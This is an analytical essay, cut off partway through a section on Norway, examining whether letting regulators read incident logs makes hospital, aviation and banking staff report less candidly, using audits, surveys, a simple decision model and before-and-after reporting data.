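# Does regulator access to incident logs make people report less candidly? The evidence from hospitals, aviation and banking

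## Incident logs, who reads them, and how candour can be measured

An incident log is an organisation's internal record of incidents, which caused harm or broke a safety rule, and near misses, which could have caused harm but did not. Hospitals, airlines, air traffic control services and banks keep these logs to find hazards before they do more damage. The people who write the entries were usually there, and they are often describing their own mistakes.

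Regulators have good reason to want to read incident logs, which may hold dozens of warnings about a hazard that an inspector would otherwise discover only after an accident. But a log is useful only if people write frankly in it, and they may write differently if they know an outsider will read it. Practitioners warn of a chilling effect, in which staff file fewer, less complete or less frank reports because they fear what readers will do with them. The same concern applies to inspectors who would read the logs of companies developing advanced AI systems. Testing for this effect requires a way to tell whether people have become less candid, and the number of reports is a poor measure of candour.

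### From event to entry

England's National Reporting and Learning System began collecting incident reports from public hospitals in 2003, and its form gives a fair idea of what an entry contains. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, describe drop-down fields for the type of incident, the place, the time, the patient's age and sex, and the degree of harm, from none to death. The reporter then explains in a free-text box what happened and what anyone did about it. The form also asks for the reporter's job, but only 16% of reports included it.

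An event reaches the log only if someone notices it, judges it reportable and writes it up, and a manager then accepts and classifies the report. Azaroff, Levenstein and Wegman (2002), in *Occupational Injury and Illness Surveillance*, treat each step as a filter that lets only some events through. They cite a study of 98 employees at several American industrial facilities. More than 85% had a work-related injury or illness, and 30% had lost working time or faced restrictions because of one, yet fewer than 5% had officially reported a problem. Employees' reasons included fear of discipline and of a reputation for complaining. Under-reporting, the gap between the events that happened and the events people reported, can therefore be very large before a regulator or any other outsider asks to see the log.

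Staff may also leave events out of the log for reasons other than fear. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, found that in many cases staff did not consider the event to be harm.

Managers also filter reports, and the prospect of a regulator's involvement does influence them. Azaroff and colleagues cite a 1987 National Academy of Sciences review, which found that several of the largest US corporations wilfully under-recorded injuries, partly to avoid safety inspections. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Efforts To Track and Mitigate Air Traffic Losses of Separation* (2013) describes how managers at the Dallas/Fort Worth approach-control facility deliberately relabelled controllers' errors as pilots' errors or as non-events to keep the facility's error count down. Investigators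 found the practice in 2005 and again in 2008. In such cases, front-line staff may have reported candidly before managers distorted the record.

Incidents can also be filtered out between the log and the regulator. Regulator access, a supervisor's right to read the log, may mean receiving the reports that an organisation forwards or inspecting the log on site. In a sample of 94 harm events that hospitals had logged, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* identified 15 that federal or state rules required the hospitals to report externally. The hospitals had reported 5 of these, but an inspector on site could have seen all 15.

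### Four kinds of exposure

The person who writes a log entry may fear four things. A regulator can read the entry. The press or the public can read it (public disclosure). A court can use it in a lawsuit for damages or a criminal trial. An employer or an authority can punish people named in the entry, with anything from a reprimand to the loss of a licence.

A regulator can read every incident report while giving up most of its power to punish. EUROCONTROL's *Establishment of 'Just Culture' Principles in ATM Safety Data Reporting and Assessment* (2006), guidance from the European air navigation organisation, describes how the UK Civil Aviation Authority read the reports it required from the industry but promised not to prosecute unpremeditated or inadvertent breaches that it learned of only from a report. This immunity excluded gross negligence.

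A 1996 US statute requires the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates aviation and runs air traffic control, to withhold voluntarily supplied safety information from the public. EUROCONTROL defends the statute by arguing that the public loses nothing, because the FAA would not otherwise receive the information. This assumes that airlines would have kept silent, which a sceptic about chilling would dispute. The statute did not settle whether courts may grant access to such information. After two airline crashes in the 1990s, litigants sought confidential safety information. One judge refused access, on the preliminary view that the airline's reporting programme mattered more, and another granted it.

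EUROCONTROL's list of misuses, which it took from an international data-sharing initiative, consists of punishment or enforcement, public access, criminal sanctions and civil litigation. The list includes regulators only as possible punishers, and has no entry for a regulator who reads a report but takes no action against its writer.

Most claims about chilling do not separate the four. The same guidance attributes reduced reporting to the "cumulative effect" of fines, licence suspensions and slanted media coverage, without estimating how much each contributed. This matters because the remedies differ. A legislature can let a regulator read a log and still forbid publication, limit use in court and grant immunity to the writer. If prosecution silences people, that supports limiting use in court and granting immunity, but is not by itself a reason to stop the regulator from reading the log.

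Organisations can also protect the reporter's identity, either through anonymous reporting, where nobody knows who reported, or through confidential reporting, where the receiver knows but may not reveal it. The handbook chapter *Motivations for Incident Reporting* explains that investigators can hardly check whether an anonymous report is spurious, and that they risk exposing the reporter if they ask around the workgroup. With confidential reporting, they can still talk to the reporter. On Britain's railways, investigators for a confidential scheme called CIRAS interviewed the reporter away from the workplace, returned the original form without copying it, and removed identifying details before further analysis. Managers saw only anonymised reports, every three months. After those steps nobody could link the record to a person, so the scheme no longer depended on anyone keeping a promise.

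### Why a count of reports measures neither candour nor safety

The number of entries in a log is the product of three quantities:

reports = events in scope × share noticed × share of those reported

Suppose 1,000 events fall within the definition of a reportable event, staff notice half of them, and they report 10% of what they notice. The log gains 50 reports. Giving a regulator access to the log could change any of these figures.

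| Situation | Events in scope | Share noticed | Share of those reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 1,000 | 50% | 10% | 50 |
| Fear halves the reporting share | 1,000 | 50% | 5% | 25 |
| Fear halves it, and a new law doubles the events in scope | 2,000 | 50% | 5% | 50 |

In the last row, staff are half as willing to report as they were at the start, but the count is the same. Anyone comparing totals would conclude that access had not reduced candour. It is just as easy to mistake a higher count for greater candour, because better detection raises the count even if staff are no franker. The equation also leaves out the content of the reports, so fifty evasive entries count the same as fifty honest ones.

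In American air traffic control, the number of errors, the rules for counting them, the means of detecting them and the willingness to report them may all have changed at once. Between fiscal years 2009 and 2010, the recorded number of operational errors, in which a controller lets aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, rose 53%, from 1,234 to 1,887. The FAA attributed most of the rise to increased reporting, partly through a new programme that let controllers report without punishment. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General was not convinced. The FAA's oversight arm had revoked a waiver for simultaneous landings in Southern California, so 147 routine landings were counted as errors. Better radar and voice replay had made errors easier to confirm. Better reporting could also hardly explain all of the 39% rise, from 353 to 489, at the centres that handle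 high-altitude traffic, because computers there had detected errors automatically for years.

In the auditors' figures, the count without the automated centres and the 147 reclassified landings rises from 881 to 1,251, or 42%. That is barely more than the rise at the automated centres, so on this comparison franker reporting explains little of the increase. GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a report by the US Congress's audit office, covers a longer period, from the second quarter of fiscal 2008 to the same quarter of 2011. The rate of errors around airports, where people entered reports by hand, rose 97%, against 13% for high-altitude traffic. Over the same period, the FAA removed controllers' names from the central database and stopped setting each facility a maximum number of incidents. A large reporting effect is plausible over those three years, though risk may not have grown at the same pace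 in the two kinds of airspace.

Report counts are also a poor measure of safety. England's hospital regulator was already using reporting rates to assess hospitals when Howell and colleagues compared those rates with other indicators. In data for 2011, a hospital's reporting rate had essentially no correlation with its mortality (−0.01) and no significant correlation with patients' ratings of their care (0.09). They advised against using reporting rates to judge hospital safety. A falling count can also mislead. Recorded injury rates in American workplaces dropped sharply in the 1990s, but Azaroff, Lax and colleagues argue in *Wounding the Messenger* that part of the apparent improvement probably arose because insecure work and falling wages kept employees from reporting injuries.

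### Better measures of candour

One partial fix is to track a category of event whose definition did not change. This removes the crudest distortion, which comes from changes in what is counted. The FAA's total for 2011, for example, looked flat at 1,895, but the agency had reclassified 157 runway events at Charlotte as non-events. With those included, the total would have risen by about 9%.

A stronger check compares the log with an independent count of the same events, from patients' charts, radar or automatic recording. Reports divided by that count give the share of events that staff both noticed and reported. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, did this for 14 Dutch hospitals. Nurses and physicians reviewed 5,375 patient records from 2004 and found 498 injuries caused by medical care. Staff had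 reported 10 of them, or 2%. Adding patients' complaints and legal claims brought the total to 18. Staff had filed 353 incident reports about patients in the sample, but only 12 described one of the injuries the reviewers found. A low share therefore doesn't mean that staff report nothing, and the change in that share after access changes is the informative measure of chilling.

Independent counts also leave out some incidents. When the FAA extended automatic detection to the airspace around airports, its staff investigated only the alerts in which aircraft had kept less than 70% of the required distance. In hospitals, chart review is expensive, and the chart may not record a mistake that someone caught in time.

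The ratio of near misses to serious events is worth watching because a death is hard to leave out of the record, whereas sometimes only one person knows about a near miss. If people become afraid to report, near misses should disappear first and the ratio should fall. However, there is no natural value to compare it with. About 70% of the English hospital reports described events without harm, while near misses made up only 26% of the reports in *Detecting Patient Safety Errors by Characterizing Incidents Reported by Medical Imaging Staff*, and the two categories do not quite match. The ratio can also rise while candour falls. Some European air traffic services must pass every incident to the police or to prosecutors, and *Motivations for Incident Reporting* notes EUROCONTROL's concern that controllers and pilots there will downgrade the severity of what they report. Recording serious events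 as minor ones would raise the ratio. Defensive reporting, in which people file many trivial or carefully worded reports to protect themselves, could have the same effect.

Candour can also be judged from the text of the reports, where it ought to be most visible. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system and root cause analysis* examined 81 surgical incidents that staff at a Scottish teaching hospital had graded as most serious. Vital information was missing from 31 of the reports, and 19 did not meet the criteria for that grade. *Beyond the report* compared interviews with maternity staff with their incident reports. It found that the reports focused on transfers, documentation, monitoring and bad outcomes and said little about how colleagues had dealt with one another, and it concluded that what staff regard as legitimate or defensible shapes what they write. Haste and badly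 designed forms also produce thin reports, so a single review of the text is weak evidence that staff were afraid. Comparing reports from before and after a change in access would give much better evidence, particularly if the reviewers did not know which period each report came from.

### Which studies deserve more weight

Much of the evidence on chilling consists of opinion surveys in which staff or managers say whether they would report less if an outsider could read the log. These surveys show that the fear exists, but not that anyone acts on it. Some respondents also have an interest in keeping regulators out.

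Comparisons between organisations at a single point in time are somewhat better because they use actual reports. Howell and colleagues found fewer reports at hospitals where staff said that management punished people involved in incidents (a correlation of −0.18) and more where staff said that management treated reports confidentially (0.17). Both correlations are in the expected direction but weak, and hospitals that punish staff may differ from the rest in other ways.

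Comparing report counts before and after a change in one organisation gives better evidence of cause and effect, but any factor in the reporting equation could still have affected the count, so the size of the difference matters. After a 2001 law made reporting confidential and non-punitive for Danish aviation staff, air traffic control reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900, according to EUROCONTROL. Drift in definitions could explain a 20% change, but it could not plausibly explain a rise this large.

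The most convincing design adds a control group of similar organisations or events that the change did not affect, and ideally an independent count as well. It assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in the same way, and the FAA figures show a real risk that this assumption is wrong. Even a perfect control group measures only the combined effect of everything that changed. The Danish law changed confidentiality and punishment together, so no comparison with another country could show which of them mattered. That requires a case in which only one kind of exposure changed, and a small study of such a case may be more useful than a large study of several simultaneous changes.

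## Three views of what outside access does to reporting

Views on opening incident logs to outsiders fall roughly into three camps. Hospital and professional associations mostly hold that access silences staff. Sceptics reply that staff leave most events out of the log for reasons other than fear, so access does little harm and may reveal hidden events. A third camp, which follows the psychologist James Reason, holds that the effect depends on who reads the reports, what readers may do with them and what protection the writers have.

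### Access silences staff

People who report incidents are often admitting their own mistakes, and sometimes the report is the only evidence against them. EUROCONTROL gives the example of a mechanic who installs a part wrongly because the maintenance manual is confusing. If the mechanic reports the mistake, the airline can correct the manual. But if the airline or the authorities punish the mechanic, other mechanics learn to keep quiet and the manual stays in use, perhaps until it causes an accident. One punishment can therefore prevent many reports, because others with similar mistakes to admit take note of it.

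The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets standards for air travel, wrote this argument into Annex 13, its rules on accident investigation. In the version that EUROCONTROL reproduced in 2006, a state may release investigators' records, such as witness statements and cockpit voice recordings, for purposes other than accident investigation only if its judicial authorities decide that disclosure outweighs the damage to current and future investigations. According to a note in the annex, disciplinary bodies and courts could misuse what people had told investigators voluntarily, and people might then stop speaking openly. In 2004 ICAO's assembly also called for legal guidance on protecting information in incident reporting systems, including mandatory ones.

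Under Annex 13, however, government investigators take the statements and read all of them. The annex limits only what happens to the records afterwards, so it does not treat officials reading them as the danger.

Graff Zivin and Pfaff (2004), in *To err on humans is not benign*, describe how American hospitals objected on similar grounds to a policy of the Joint Commission, the main body that accredits them. The policy gave hospitals 45 days to analyse the causes of each unexpected death or serious injury and draw up a plan to address them. Hospitals that missed the deadline would put their accreditation at risk. The American Hospital Association urged its members not to comply, citing increased exposure to liability, and a society of hospital risk managers called the policy a "boon to the legal profession". The hospitals objected mainly because patients' lawyers might obtain the analyses,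 not because the Joint Commission would read them.

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) likewise calls for places where staff can report errors voluntarily without risking disciplinary action or legal discovery, in which one side in a lawsuit obtains the other's documents. After a Tennessee jury convicted the nurse RaDonda Vaught in 2022 over a fatal drug error, nursing associations warned that the conviction could discourage reporting. Pilots' and controllers' unions have long opposed the use of safety reports in prosecutions. American courts accept a related argument about candour when they protect confidential exchanges between banks and their examiners.

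Hospital executives shared the worry. *Error Reporting and Disclosure Systems* (Weissman, Annas and colleagues, 2005) surveyed chief executives and chief operating officers at randomly selected hospitals in six US states in 2002–03. Two of the states had mandatory reporting with public disclosure, two had mandatory reporting without it, and two had no mandatory system. Leaders of 203 of the 320 hospitals replied. Of these, 69% thought that a mandatory, non-confidential system would discourage staff from reporting to the hospital's own log, 79% thought it would encourage lawsuits, and 73% expected it to have no effect on patient safety or to harm it.

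Executives do not write most incident reports, so the 69% were predicting how other people would behave. Four of the six states already had mandatory systems, and comparing internal reports from before and after those systems began could have tested the prediction. The question also combined a duty to report with a loss of confidentiality, so we cannot tell from the answers how many executives would have worried about a regulator who read the reports but kept them secret.

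*Mandatory error reporting worries hospital leaders* (2005) quotes Weissman and colleagues acknowledging that hospital leaders have "institutional biases" and that hospitals used to transparency may come to accept it. Their data hint at such acceptance. In the states with public disclosure, 22% of leaders were willing to release the hospital's name, compared with 4% to 6% elsewhere. That could mean that experience had reassured them, or that disclosure laws passed more easily where hospitals minded less. Most leaders in the states with public disclosure still objected.

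The executives also considered several hypothetical cases, and more than 90% said that their hospital would report a serious injury to the state. Far fewer said it would report a moderate or minor injury, even one they thought important enough to tell the patient about. This counts against fear of lawsuits as the explanation, because the patient is the person most likely to sue. Some executives may have thought that the state didn't require them to report lesser injuries. According to Weissman and colleagues, hospital leaders believed that state standards were sometimes unclear about what to report.

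### Fear is a minor cause of silence

People who doubt that outside access makes reporting less candid can point to audits of what staff leave out. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 report by the HHS Office of Inspector General, used a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, who left hospital in October 2008. Reviewers found 302 events in the patients' records in which medical care had caused harm. The auditors then asked each hospital whether staff had logged the event and, if not, why. Staff had logged 40 of the 293 events for which hospitals gave answers, and left an estimated 86% unreported.

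The administrators who answered sorted the unreported events into two groups. They judged that staff had not seen 62% of all events as reportable because, for example, nobody had made a perceptible mistake, the harm was slight or a known side effect, or it happened so often that staff had stopped remarking on it. Another 25% were of a type that staff commonly reported but had missed this time, and administrators suspected that staff lacked time or assumed a colleague would file the report. Fear was not among the listed reasons. Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events. Hospitals train staff to report falls, which may explain the difference, although a fall is also harder to hide than an infection.

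If the administrators were right, fear can explain at most the 25%, and logging all of those events would have raised the reporting rate from 14% to 38%. But the administrators were answering for their staff about two years after the events, and a nurse who stayed silent out of fear probably wouldn't tell a manager why. Staff had also logged only 2 of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability, which are hard to dismiss as too trivial to report. The HHS Office of Inspector General warned that hospitals might have withheld some reports from its auditors over concerns about confidentiality and liability, so the 86% figure may partly reflect hospitals' own reluctance to disclose.

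The inspector general later found 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Hospitals had missed 49% of these events, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*. The fall from 86% to 49% does not prove that staff became more candid, because the newer audit also credited hospitals with events they had found through other kinds of surveillance.

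Ignorance may also explain much of hospitals' failure to report to regulators. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported to State Adverse Event Reporting Systems* followed the 2008 events to the state authorities. About 12% of all events met a state's requirements for reporting, yet hospitals reported only 1%. In most cases where a hospital failed to make a required report, the event was missing from its own log, so the hospital had no known event to withhold. In the later audit, however, the office found that hospitals also failed to report events they knew about. They passed on only 5 of the 15 logged events that they had to report and volunteered only 7 of the other 79, though these numbers are small.

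In surveys, staff put more weight on fear than the administrators did, but it was seldom the main barrier. In *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents' experience with and barriers to incident reporting*, Kurihara, Watari and colleagues (2022) questioned 5,810 doctors in their first two years of training. Of these, 45.1% said the time a report takes was a barrier, 32.5% did not know the criteria for reporting, and only 6.3% felt they would be punished. Fear of punishment was only slightly more common among doctors who had filed no report in the past year (6.9%) than among those who had filed one (5.5%). Staff may also consider reporting pointless. A midwife interviewed for *Beyond the report* had often added recommendations to her reports but could not recall ever receiving a response.

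*Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting* reviewed 110 articles and counted 748 mentions of barriers to reporting. Fear of adverse consequences was the most frequent, with 161 mentions (22%). Only 30 of those were about litigation. Others concerned colleagues' judgement or damage to working relationships, which staff may fear whether or not an outsider reads the log. These counts reflect what researchers write about and don't measure how many reports each barrier prevents. *Systematic review of patient safety incident reporting practices in maternity care* identifies fear of consequences and the lack of a no-blame culture as the main reasons for not reporting.

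Howell and colleagues found that hospitals in England where staff felt safe reported at most modestly more incidents. The difference should be much larger if fear were the main influence on reporting. The median hospital trust filed 5.87 reports per 100 admissions in 2011, and the rate was not significantly related to the trust's size, staffing or teaching status. Among the questions in the national staff survey, the best predictor was whether the trust encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26), followed by whether it informed staff about incidents (0.23) and whether it told them what had changed as a result (0.20). The correlations for confidentiality and punishment were slightly weaker.

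The same study is also relevant to the fear of lawsuits. Hospitals with more reports tended to face fewer legal claims, but the correlation between overall reporting and claims per bed was −0.15 and not statistically significant, although the abstract calls the tendency significant. Reports of actual harm, however, were significantly more frequent at hospitals with more claims. Howell and colleagues suggest that staff may report harm when they expect a claim, to put their account on record. Such defensive reporting would mean that the prospect of a lawsuit can increase the number of reports.

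Sceptics can also argue that outside access corrects the record, and American aviation offers an example. J. Glen Moore's *FAA Near Midair Collision Reports* (1987), written for the US Congress's research service, explains that the FAA counted a near collision whenever a pilot believed one had occurred, whatever the actual distance between the aircraft. After air traffic controllers went on strike in 1981 and the government dismissed three-quarters of them, the FAA repeatedly cited a decline in near-collision reports as a sign that flying was as safe as before.

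A consumer group, the Aviation Consumer Action Project, doubted this and used the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the raw reports from the field. In a sample of three of the FAA's nine regions, it found a significant number of near collisions that had never entered the database. The FAA then investigated and found that some reports were missing from the count because its inspectors had not followed them up, and that others had never reached headquarters. It began logging every report on arrival in January 1985. It also raised its count for 1983 from 286 to 475 and its count for 1984 from 299 to 589, which changed the increase between the two years from 5% to 24%.

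Pilots had filed the missing reports all along, so the recount is evidence about the agency's record-keeping more than about pilots' candour. It does show that public access can stop reports from being lost for reasons unrelated to staff fear. The publicity did not visibly silence pilots, who filed 758 reports in 1985. But air traffic was growing and the FAA was giving near collisions new emphasis, which could have kept the number up even if pilots had become somewhat less candid.

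All the evidence about why staff stay silent today is also limited as a guide to opening the logs, because it describes fear under the present terms of access. Even if only 6% of doctors fear punishment in a system that rarely punishes anyone, doctors might report less candidly if an inspector who could suspend their licences began reading their reports.

### The terms of access decide

Reason and his followers accept that punishment silences people. They propose a just culture, in which organisations don't punish honest errors but still punish gross negligence and wilful violations. They don't conclude that organisations should keep outsiders away. A EUROCONTROL task force adopted a definition under which people aren't punished for actions in keeping with their experience and training. EUROCONTROL argues that a blanket amnesty would offend natural justice and lack credibility with workers,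 who also want protection from reckless colleagues.

In *Drawing the Line*, a paper on Dutch aviation, the Leiden University psychologist Hudson adds that the threat of prosecution suppresses reports while doing little to improve safety. He finds no evidence that it makes aviation professionals more careful, since they already fear failing by their own standards. It may even distract them by focusing their attention on what is likely to interest a prosecutor.

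EUROCONTROL examined successful schemes in several industries and lists five conditions for plentiful and informative reports. Staff need protection from disciplinary proceedings as far as the law allows. The scheme should keep their names confidential or remove them. The body that collects the reports should be separate from any body that can punish. The system should be quick and useful, and filing a report should be easy. EUROCONTROL looked only at successes, so it would have missed any scheme that met all five conditions and still failed.

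EUROCONTROL's reasoning implies that staff are safer reporting to an outsider who collects reports but cannot punish the people who write them than to their own manager. It suggests that staff may prefer to report to a safety regulator because an employer can dismiss them. But it notes that the regulator may have the power to suspend or withdraw a controller's licence.

Hudson proposes terms of this kind for the Netherlands. Aviation staff would be legally required to report and would have wide immunity when they did. The reports would go to a specialist body separate from the aviation inspectorate. His stated reason for bypassing the inspectorate is that analysing human error takes expertise, not that staff would fear the inspectorate.

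In a just culture, someone has to decide which errors were honest. EUROCONTROL recommends a series of questions called the substitution test. Investigators ask whether the person intended the act, whether illness or an unauthorised substance played a part, and whether the person broke a rule, knowingly or not. They then ask whether someone else in the same position would probably have done the same. If so, the error is very likely blameless. Finally, they look at the person's history of unsafe acts.

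Staff deciding whether to report have to guess how all this will turn out, and Hudson explains why they might be pessimistic. People who know that an event ended badly tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was and to explain other people's mistakes by character rather than circumstances. A prosecutor with both biases could see recklessness in an ordinary slip. Hudson proposes that a committee with equal numbers from the aviation sector and the prosecution service draw up a list of unacceptable acts in advance and revise it as reports come in.

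The English data only partly support the just culture school. Trusts that staff described as punitive reported less. But the reporting rate had almost no correlation (0.07) with whether staff said their trust treats those involved in incidents fairly, which is the survey question closest to the idea of a just culture. A single question may measure fairness badly, but if fairness is central to reporting, as this school holds, we would expect a clearer result.

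Some lawyers dispute that reducing liability is the way to get better information. Hyman and Silver, in the *Cornell Law Review*, argue that injured patients so rarely bring claims that the law puts too little pressure on hospitals to improve, and that limiting liability further could harm patients. But they also recommend rewarding people who report errors, so they too would change the terms on which staff report.

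### A model in which all three can be right

A simple calculation shows how these views can each be correct in different circumstances. Suppose someone has made a mistake and is deciding whether to report it. Let *b* be the benefit they see in reporting, such as a safer workplace or a clear conscience, and let *c* be the effort. Let *P* be the penalty they expect if they report and *Q* the penalty if they conceal the event and someone finds out, which happens with probability *f*. Penalties include embarrassment and lawsuits as well as official sanctions. Reporting is worth *b* − *c* − *P* to them, and concealment costs them *fQ* on average. They report when

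*b* + *fQ* > *c* + *P*

With *b* = *c* = 1, *P* = 2 and *Q* = 10, reporting is worthwhile when *f* exceeds 0.2. If *P* rises to 6, *f* must exceed 0.6. The units are arbitrary and only the comparison matters.

An outsider's access to the log can raise both *P* and *f*, which have opposite effects on reporting. The table starts with a person who is exactly undecided about whether to report, then shows three kinds of outside access.

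| Situation | *f* | *P* | *b* + *fQ* | *c* + *P* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before access | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | Undecided |
| The inspector can punish people who report | 0.4 | 6 | 5 | 7 | Conceals |
| The inspector cannot punish people who report | 0.4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | Reports |
| The inspector can punish, but concealment usually fails | 0.7 | 6 | 8 | 7 | Reports |

The hospital associations have the second row in mind. Sceptics can point to the last two rows, and the just culture school can point to the difference between the second and third. In general, access makes reporting more attractive when it raises *fQ* by more than it raises *P*. If *Q* is 10, a rise of ten percentage points in the chance of discovery offsets a one-unit rise in *P*.

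Reading the log does little by itself to raise *f*, because the log contains only what staff have written in it. An inspector will not find a concealed event there unless a colleague reported it. To raise *f*, the inspector has to compare the log with something else, such as patients' charts, radar recordings or interviews. A regulator that can punish and can read the log, but cannot check it, would therefore raise *P* and leave *f* almost unchanged, which is the worst combination for candour.

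The chance of discovery also varies between events. For a near miss that only one person noticed, *f* is close to zero, and no threat to punish concealment will get it reported. If *f* is 0.05 in the example, the person reports only if *P* is below 0.5. Access on harsh terms could therefore stop people reporting near misses while they still report serious incidents. The hospital executives' answers to Weissman and colleagues fit this pattern, since serious injuries were reported almost always and lesser ones much less often. But state rules that concentrate on serious injuries would produce the same pattern even if nobody were afraid to report.

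A legislature can also change *Q*. If a new offence of concealment doubles *Q* to 20 while *P* stays at 6, the required *f* falls from 0.6 to 0.3. Mandatory reporting relies on this effect, and it works only where *f* is well above zero.

The model applies only to people who have recognised an event as reportable, so it cannot explain the 62% of harm events that, according to administrators, staff did not recognise as reportable. It also treats reporting as a yes-or-no choice, although a nervous employee can reduce *P* by filing a report too vague to incriminate anyone. The quantities in the model are the employee's beliefs. A regulator may have promised immunity and kept the promise for years, but *P* is still high for an employee who has never heard of it.

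### Graff Zivin and Pfaff's model

Graff Zivin and Pfaff modelled the same problem for hospitals. In their model, a hospital decides whether to pay for a system to report and analyse errors. The system shows how to prevent an error from recurring, and the hospital then decides whether prevention is worth the cost. The hospital counts harm to patients as a loss, but a smaller one than the loss to society as a whole. A regulator or court makes up the difference with a penalty.

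If the chance of detection were fixed, setting the penalty would be straightforward. Suppose an error costs society 10 more than the hospital would take into account by itself. The expected penalty should then be 10, so if the authorities detect half of all errors, the penalty for each detected error should be 20.

A reporting system can leave a hospital worse off because it creates evidence of the hospital's errors. Suppose the authorities detect 50% of errors at a hospital with such a system and only 20% at one without. With a uniform penalty of 20, the first hospital expects to pay 10 for each uncorrected error and the second expects to pay 4. Graff Zivin and Pfaff prove that a uniform penalty set at the right level for correcting known errors will always lead hospitals to invest too little in finding errors.

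Their remedy is to equalise the expected penalties. If *d* is the chance of detection without a reporting system and *D* the chance with one, the penalties should satisfy

*D* × (penalty with a system) = *d* × (penalty without one)

In the example, the hospital without a reporting system should face a penalty of 50 for a detected error, and the hospital with one should face a penalty of 20. Each then has an expected penalty of 10, so having a reporting system no longer puts a hospital at a legal disadvantage. The penalty in the model includes loss of reputation. If bad publicity from a detected error does damage worth 5 to either hospital, the fines should be 45 and 15.

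This is close to the simple model above. If a report makes detection certain, *D* equals 1, and under the rule the penalty for reporting should equal the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty for concealment, or *P* = *fQ*. With *f* at 0.2 and *Q* at 10, *P* is 2, the value at which the person in the example was undecided. A lower penalty would favour reporting.

Graff Zivin and Pfaff disagree with people who want to keep reports out of court altogether. They accept that this protection would remove the disincentive to report, but argue that it would make it harder for injured patients to get compensation. It could also give hospitals a safe place to store incriminating evidence, which would weaken their reasons to prevent errors. Under their scheme, a hospital that reports still pays for the harm it causes, but pays less for each detected error.

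They also consider the case where doctors and hospital managers have different interests. The hospital wants to know about errors but can learn of them only from its doctors, who risk a damaged reputation and malpractice costs if they report. Because the hospital cannot observe how hard its doctors look for errors, it has to reward them for results. This raises the cost of a reporting system, so some hospitals that would otherwise have adopted one will not. A discount offered to the organisation therefore reaches the person who writes the entry only if the organisation passes it on.

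In practice, a hospital could install a reporting system to earn the discount and then make little use of it. Graff Zivin and Pfaff suggest that courts consider how an error was discovered and reduce the penalty if it was found through the hospital's own records. They also suggest a higher penalty for an error that any serious analysis would have led the hospital to correct. Regulators would need to estimate how much a reporting system raises the chance of detection, and the paper has no data on this. However, the US Environmental Protection Agency has long run a comparable scheme, in which penalty reductions depend on evidence of a company's efforts to audit itself.

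### Where the views part

The disagreement is about a few questions of fact. The first is whether giving a regulator access to a log changes reporting even when nobody gains a new power to punish or publish. If staff dislike any additional reader, reports should fall. The just culture school expects no fall, and sceptics expect either no change or a rise, as managers stop discarding reports that an inspector might ask about.

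Both the hospital associations and the just culture school predict that staff will report less to someone who can fine them or suspend their licences, and more once that person grants them immunity. Sceptics expect both effects to be small, because they attribute most silence to lack of time, unclear rules and failure to recognise harm.

People in the same camp disagree about publication. The American hospital executives wanted to keep the names of both hospitals and employees confidential, but the two protections serve different people. An employee who is never named may lose nothing when a newspaper names the hospital, while the managers who classify reports have a strong reason to care. If so, publication would distort how managers classify reports after staff have written them, and a survey of staff would miss the effect.

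Prosecutions for honest errors are rare, so a single case hardly changes anyone's real risk, but it can change what people believe about that risk. In the simple model, if an employee comes to think that a report carries a 1% chance of prosecution, with a penalty of 400, *P* rises by 4, from 2 to 6, and the required chance of discovery rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The model also implies that the effect of a prosecution depends on how the prosecutor learned of the event. If the case began with the defendant's own report, it raises the expected penalty for reporting. If the defendant had hidden the event, the case instead raises the expected penalty for concealment, and colleagues who understand the difference should report more.

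## Whether a supervisor's reading alone changes what hospitals report

Incident reports rose steeply in the two best hospital cases, but neither case fully isolates the effect of a regulator reading them. In 2012 Norway moved mandatory reports from its health supervisor to a state body that could not punish anyone. In Massachusetts the regulator kept the same powers and kept reports as confidential as before, but in 2003 it began pressing hospitals for the reports they owed.

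### Norway changes the reader

From 1993, Norwegian law required hospitals to report events that seriously injured a patient or could have done so. The reports went to Helsetilsynet, the national health supervisor, which can start proceedings against individual health workers. On 1 July 2012, Kunnskapssenteret, a national knowledge centre for the health services with no regulatory powers, began receiving the reports instead. *Høringsnotat om avvikling av meldingsordningen*, a later consultation paper from the health ministry, says the criteria for reporting stayed the same. But from then on, nobody could use a report to open a supervisory or criminal case against the person who filed it or anyone else involved.

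The centre received 3,493 reports in its first five months (Saastad, Flesland and Lindahl, 2012, *Meldeordningen for uønskede hendelser i spesialisthelsetjenesten*), while the supervisor had been receiving slightly more than 2,000 a year. In an evaluation for the ministry, the research institute SINTEF compared the years before and after the change (Lippestad, Melby and colleagues, 2014, *Evaluering av meldeordning om uønskede hendelser i spesialisthelsetjenesten*). The last column of the table covers a separate duty, dating from 2010, to alert the supervisor to the most serious events.

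| Year | All reports under the 1993 duty | Serious injuries | Deaths | Alerts to the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 2,059 | 666 | 443 | – |
| 2010 | 2,265 | 692 | 373 | 72 (seven months) |
| 2011 | 2,146 | 723 | 435 | 140 |
| 2013 | 9,531 | 760 | 313 | 399 |

After three flat years, the total more than quadrupled. At face value, the supervisor had been suppressing three reports out of every four.

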